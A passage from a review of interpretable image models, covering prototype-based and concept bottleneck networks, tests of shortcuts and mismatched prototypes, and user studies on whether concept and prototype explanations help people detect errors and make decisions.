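4. It turns the scores into weights and trains the network towards the weighted average.
5. On later passes, it also tries changes to the assignments and tends to keep those that match better.

Suppose two digit images have the sum 10. Nine pairs of digits can produce this sum, and the probabilities from the prototypes determine how much weight each pair gets. If the first image has a probability of 0.7 for 3 and 0.2 for 8, and the second has 0.6 for 7 and 0.1 for 2, then the pair (3, 7) scores 0.42 and (8, 2) scores 0.02. If the other pairs score practically zero, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and training moves the network towards classifying the first image as a 3.

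Soft-PNet uses the same logical loss for every task, whereas previous methods needed a new one for each. Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with a version of soft grounding without prototypes, and with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method. The figures are concept accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Task | No prototypes | Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method | Soft-PNet |
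|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 96.4 ± 6.3 |
| Visual Sudoku | 31.8 ± 16.0 | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |
| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 90.3 ± 2.2 |

The task in Visual Sudoku is to decide whether a small board of handwritten digits is valid. The method without prototypes judged 75.8% of the boards correctly but misread two thirds of the digits, which shows that it relied on a shortcut.

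In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98% ± 1 on MNIST-EvenOdd for the same combination of prototypes and logical loss, but the rerun in the middle column gave 85% ± 17. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the spread to runs that learned shortcuts. One labelled image per digit therefore doesn't guarantee the right meanings, and a single training run can make the method look more reliable than it is.

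On Sudoku, Soft-PNet's digit accuracy fell from 98.6% to 90.0% without prototypes, and to 73.0% with only one stored assignment per example instead of several. These results contradict Galván-López and colleagues' claim that removing the prototypes is the most damaging change to their method. Soft-PNet also needs a varied collection of valid assignments, which may be hard to generate for a task like driving.

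### Concepts that respond to the wrong part

Training on concept labels prevents most swaps between concepts, but it doesn't ensure that a network uses the right part of the image to detect each one. The cleaned labels in the CUB bird dataset describe the species rather than the individual bird, so "red throat" can come to mean "looks like a ruby-throated hummingbird".

Alshami and colleagues tested this with SUB, a set of synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute replaces another. Six models trained on CUB detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognised that the old attribute was gone in 50% to 61% of cases. On ordinary photographs, most of these models had 95% or 96% concept accuracy. Rounding made no clear difference, so a model can have no measurable leakage and still fail this test.

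A second test checks whether the models base each concept on the correct body part. An attribution method marks the pixels that influenced the concept, and the score is the share of that influence inside the correct part. With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, the shares were 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. With another method, the CUB shares were 53% to 68%, so the exact figures reflect the attribution method as much as the models. A high share is also harder to reach when the parts are small. The SUB results are stronger evidence because they depend only on the models' answers.

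### When the displayed patch did not cause the match

When ProtoPNet displays the image patch that matched a prototype, pixels far outside that patch may have produced the match. ProtoPNet compares vectors, and the patch it displays shows only the position of the matching vector. On a 7 × 7 grid, each vector nominally stands for one forty-ninth of the photograph. But the deep image networks that produce the grid combine information over much larger areas, so a single vector can depend on most or all of the photograph.

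Researchers have developed several automatic tests for this mismatch. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that image changes people hardly notice, such as crafted noise or even JPEG compression, could cause ProtoPNet to make wrong matches. If a belly matches a head prototype after such a change, the prototype does not stand for what a person sees in its picture.

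Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023) proposed scores for consistency and stability, which use the body parts labeled in the CUB bird photographs. A prototype is consistent if the box marking its match covers the same part in different photographs. If the box covers the head in 45 of 50 photographs, "head" is a fair name for the prototype, but no name fits if it covers the head in 20, the wing in 15 and a branch in 15. Stability measures whether the box stays on the same part when slight noise is added to the photograph. Neither score shows whether a prototype whose box always covers the head responds to the head or to the whole bird.

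Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) changed the photograph outside the highlighted region and measured how far the match moved or weakened. If that region contained the reason for the match, such changes should have no effect. The researchers called the influence of the surroundings spatial misalignment and proposed a way to reduce it.

These tests date from 2021 to 2023 and cover ProtoPNet and its relatives, so they don't give error rates for the prototype networks of 2026. But the cause of the errors remains in any network that compares vectors from a late layer, including ProtoTree and prototype trees on transformers.

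### Prototypes that show what a concept means

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine named concepts with prototypes so that a person can compare the two. The model predicts a label in these steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and lips of a face, and blacks out everything else.
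2. An encoder turns each part into a vector.
3. The prototype selector compares this vector with every prototype and converts the similarities into probabilities with a softmax.
4. The concept decoder gives each prototype a probability for every concept, and the part receives the average of these, weighted by the selector.
5. The model rounds the concept values and passes them to f.

Suppose the selector gives three prototypes probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and their values for "red" are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. The part's value for "red" is then 0.76 + 0.135 + 0.0025, or about 0.90, so the model counts it as red.

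An image decoder turns each prototype vector into a picture. During training, the model encodes this picture again and uses the result in place of the original vector, so a prototype can't hold information that is missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the model replaces each decoded picture with the closest part of a real image, which stays fixed from then on.

The person inspects a table with one row per prototype. Each row shows the picture and its concepts, for example a small cyan metal sphere beside "small, cyan, sphere, metal". Reading the table by concept gives a definition:

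red ↔ looks like picture 1 ∨ looks like picture 2

This definition is only approximate when the selector spreads its probability over several prototypes. If the closest prototype is red and has probability 0.40, while two others that are not red have 0.35 and 0.25, the weighted average for red is 0.40 and the model predicts "not red".

#### Correcting a concept

A person who finds a prototype that shows a 3 but is labelled "digit is 1" can change the label, delete the prototype or add a new one. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured digits in which 30% of the 3s were labelled 1 and 30% of the 4s were labelled 8. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and editing them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. These changes repair the model for all later images, whereas a correction in an ordinary concept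 bottleneck model applies to only one image.

People can also correct a single prediction. For example, if they set "red throat" to true, the model can discard every prototype that conflicts with this value, which may correct other concepts too. This helped most on CUB, where the concepts are strongly related. On CelebA, correcting one concept at a time worked better.

#### Accuracy and segmentation

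The table gives accuracy in percent. For the concepts, it is balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Bottleneck, concepts | Prototype-grounded, concepts | Bottleneck, label | Prototype-grounded, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| CelebA | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| CUB | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly, but the model needs a good way to segment the images. The digit and face datasets came with masks for training a segmentation network. For scenes with simple objects, Colamonaco and colleagues used the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network, and supplied bounding boxes to locate the objects.

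On CUB, each prototype is a whole, unsegmented photograph. The model works on vectors from an image network already trained on the species and concept labels, and the decoder reconstructs those vectors instead of pictures. Someone checking "red throat" must therefore look through up to 350 photographs of whole birds, and can't tell whether the throat, the wing or the background caused a match. The guarantee that a prototype holds nothing beyond its picture does not hold for this version.

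#### Which failures it addresses

The model does the most to prevent mismatched prototypes, provided that it has segmented parts. It blacks out the pixels outside each part, so they can't affect that part's match. Within the part, "looks like" still means "has a similar vector", and Colamonaco and colleagues did not test whether compression or image changes that people can't see can alter which prototype the model chooses.

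It offers some protection against shortcuts. Training requires concept labels, which already exclude most swaps. Any remaining swap would appear in the table, for example as a picture of a 4 beside "digit is 8", but someone would have to notice it, and the table for CelebA has 120 rows.

Colamonaco and colleagues' model guards against leakage by rounding the concept values, which any bottleneck model could do. Because the concepts and the label are trained together, each rounded value could still carry one bit that helps predict the label instead of representing the named concept. Colamonaco and colleagues report no leakage scores.

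## What people can do with concept and prototype explanations

How useful a table of prototypes or an editable concept is depends on the person using it. Koh and colleagues simulated their expert, and most of the other tests so far also ran without human readers. Researchers who do recruit people can test four different things:

- Agreement: does the person think that the matched patch looks like the prototype?
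- Prediction: can the person tell from the explanation what the model will answer?
- Error detection: can the person tell when the answer is wrong?
- Decision quality: does the person get more cases right with the model's help?

A person who succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at another. Suppose a network mistakes a grackle for a yellow-headed blackbird and displays a prototype of a black body. A person may agree that the two bodies look alike, correctly predict that the network will answer "blackbird", and accept the wrong answer because of that resemblance.

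### Whether the patch looks like the prototype

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test.

In the first task, workers saw prototypes from two networks and marked one, both or neither as good. A good prototype was one whose highlighted region showed an identifying part of the subject and nothing else. In the second task, they judged in the same way whether a prototype showed the same thing as the patch it matched. Someone who clicked at random would approve half the items in either task. In the third task, described below, workers predicted the network's answer. All figures are percentages.

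| Network | Good prototypes | Similar matches | Answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |

People approved nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about one in three of its matches. A reader may understand the prototype "red chest" but dispute that a photograph contains one. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network can classify a photograph correctly if the photograph is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, so the two need not look alike. In one test, TesNet was about 88% accurate with a single prototype for each of seven classes, although the matches looked very different from the prototypes.

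In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar gap when they asked people to rate matches on a four-point scale. For ProtoTree, these ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. They found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either, but the reported p-values fit a sample of only about ten points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

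### Predicting the answer

In the third task, workers saw the ten prototypes that best matched a photograph, each with a class number and a confidence relative to the top match. They guessed which class the network had chosen. Chance accuracy depended on how many classes were listed. People did very well with every method except ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes.

However, a worker could solve this task without looking at the pictures by picking the class number that appeared most often near the top. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds met this condition.

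Kim and colleagues showed workers explanations for the four most likely species, without names or scores, and asked them to choose the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With fifty people per model, workers were right in 54.5% of cases for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. For these two networks, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the right choice was always the network's own answer. These results are therefore little evidence of how well people can detect a network's errors.

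The ProtoTree task was also much simpler than following a real path. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, people decided only whether the prototypes at the last two nodes were present. A score of 33.8% corresponds to judging each node correctly about 58% of the time, if the two judgments were equally hard and independent.

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE hid the network's scores and relied on ratings that people interpret differently. They left ProtoTree out of their own prediction task because a tree didn't fit the task's design, and they credit HIVE with finding that people can interpret the tree structure. But that finding comes from a simple tree for classifying fruit, on which participants answered 86.5% of questions correctly. It shows that participants understood decision trees and that their difficulty with ProtoTree was in judging the prototypes.

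### Noticing a wrong answer

In another HIVE task, people saw one answer with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct. Half of the ten answers were wrong, so guessing would again give 50%. GradCAM and BagNet explain an answer with a heatmap of the photograph instead of prototypes. Fifty people tested each model on birds:

| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
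|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |

People accepted ProtoTree's wrong answers almost as often as its correct ones. Kim and colleagues then repeated the test, asking people to follow the path through the tree and mark the first step they disagreed with. Participants scored 52.8%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

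Although the explanations barely helped people find errors, they were willing to give up some accuracy to have explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk task such as naming birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

These findings are from 2021 and 2023 and concern networks published between 2018 and 2022. The workers were also not bird experts, and experts might have noticed more.

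### Concept models as advisers

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with a concept bottleneck model. They ran one application-grounded study, in which experts did a real task, and one human-grounded study, in which other people did a simplified task.

In the application-grounded study, 12 dermatology experts each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. The seven experts who changed at least one concept value were 78.6% accurate, and the other five 78.0%. All 12 had the model's help, so we can't tell from the study whether it made a difference. The experts' changes mostly kept or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but generally did not improve the model's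 diagnoses. Corrections had looked far more effective in Koh and colleagues' simulations.

In the human-grounded study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Displaying concepts, such as the total of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Sliders for changing the concepts brought no significant further gain.

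Furby and colleagues also report that players agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (86.7% compared with 77.1%). But the researchers counted agreement with any label the model gave before, during or after the changes, so these players had more chances to agree. Counting only agreement with the model's first label, the rates were 76.7% for players who changed concepts and 77.1% for those who didn't.

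### The 2026 decision-support study

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger experiments, with 705 people in total after exclusions. The experiments are human-grounded by Furby and colleagues' definition, because the participants were members of the public recruited online. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both.

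The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Bogani and colleagues kept the number low because *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) suggested that long lists are impractical. In that study, 125 people had to predict a model's output from 8, 16 or 32 concepts or from example images.

Each participant received one of four kinds of support:

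- no support
- the model's label only
- the label and the concepts the model had detected
- the same information, with the option to switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed

Each participant classified ten items. The model classified eight of them correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Bogani and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence, changes to concepts and trust in the model. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

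| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant differences among them. With birds, only the two concept groups were significantly more accurate than the group without support, but neither was significantly more accurate than the label-only group. The main comparison therefore shows that a concept model can help people, but not that its concepts help more than its label alone.

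The best evidence that concepts help people detect a model's errors comes from emails that the model misclassified. People who saw the label and the concepts were right about 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.047). The group that could edit the concepts showed no significant advantage of this kind, and neither did either concept group in the bird experiment.

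People usually changed concepts that the model had detected wrongly. With birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they made a change and 79% when they didn't. With emails, changing a concept made no significant difference. The sparrow model's final stage was 100% accurate when it received the annotated concept values, so correcting every concept should have led people to the right species nearly every time.

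The claim that concept models beat support without explanations depends largely on a further analysis of the bird task. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). But this comparison is no longer randomized, and people who edit concepts may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable gain with emails. Their own estimates make this less convincing, because the exclusion raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to no support, from 1.98 to 2.69 with birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 with emails.

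The concept groups' results may also be explained by their instructions, which listed the six features and the class each one suggests, for example that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. The other groups' instructions did not include this list. Some people may have improved because the list taught them what to look for, regardless of what the model detected. A group given the list but not the detected concepts would have shown whether the list alone improved results.

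Compared with no support, being able to edit concepts raised people's confidence in the bird task but not in the email task. Overall trust did not differ among the three groups that had a model, but people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to say the system could outperform a novice. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, people who could see the concepts but not edit them seemed more likely to reject a correct label when more of the concepts were wrong.

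Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people interact with the model. The sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the first two conditions.

### What this implies for rules

No group in these experiments saw a logical rule. The screen showed each concept as present or absent, but the model's weighted sum also depended on how strongly it had detected each one. The instructions therefore had to warn people that the same displayed concepts could lead to different labels.

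A fixed rule over rounded concepts would remove this ambiguity and let people see in advance which correction would change the answer. The selector in a model such as the Concept-Based Memory Reasoner can reintroduce the ambiguity. Rules also don't make a vague concept such as "operational tone" easier to recognise, so they probably have the same limits as lists of concepts.

Few researchers have tested logical rules on people, and the tests mostly concern agreement and prediction:

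- In *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), three people guessed the label from a rule or from a linear explanation. Their guesses matched the model better with rules.
- For *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated how many concepts in a formula were relevant and precise. The paper acknowledges that complex formulas limit who can take part in such a study.
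- *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* reports user studies in which people found learned rules about sentences explainable. Domain experts could also edit the rules.
- In a survey from 2022, people found rules from a text version of the Logic Explained Network more useful and user-friendly than LIME's scores.

The main evidence on tree paths is HIVE's test of ProtoTree, which is unfavourable. None of these studies measured whether people made better decisions with a rule than without one.

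Many claims about readability therefore rest on the form or length of the rules. Barbiero and colleagues write that people can understand a formula once its concepts have readable names, and they judge the length of their rules by the nine-literal limit discussed earlier. Nauta and colleagues likewise base their case for ProtoTree on its small number of prototypes and short paths. These are reasonable grounds to expect readable rules, but they don't show what a reader can do with them.

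### Two readings of the evidence

On one view, readable parts are valuable even if the public gains little from them, because their main users are developers and auditors. An auditor needs to find a fault only once for its repair to benefit every later user. Examples of such faults are the rule that identifies wolves by snow and trees and the ProtoTree node that separates two bird species by a green leaf.

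Some experiments support this reading. Furby and colleagues describe two studies in which people removed misleading concepts from a model whose data had changed since training. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than retraining. In another study, people edited the concepts in a system that recommends documents, and its accuracy improved by 20% to 47%.

On the other reading, an explanation that doesn't improve decisions hasn't been shown to be useful, however readable it is. Explanations can also do harm, since the people in HIVE accepted most of the wrong answers and would still have given up accuracy to keep the explanations. The wolf and leaf examples don't answer this objection. Researchers chose them after finding the fault, so they don't show how many faults a reader would miss.

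The second reading sets the right standard, but a crowdworker's accuracy on ten photographs is a poor test of a tool for auditors. The measure of success in auditing is the number of faults people find and repair. Researchers could plant known faults in a model, give half of a group of auditors its rules and the other half only its predictions, and count the faults each half finds.
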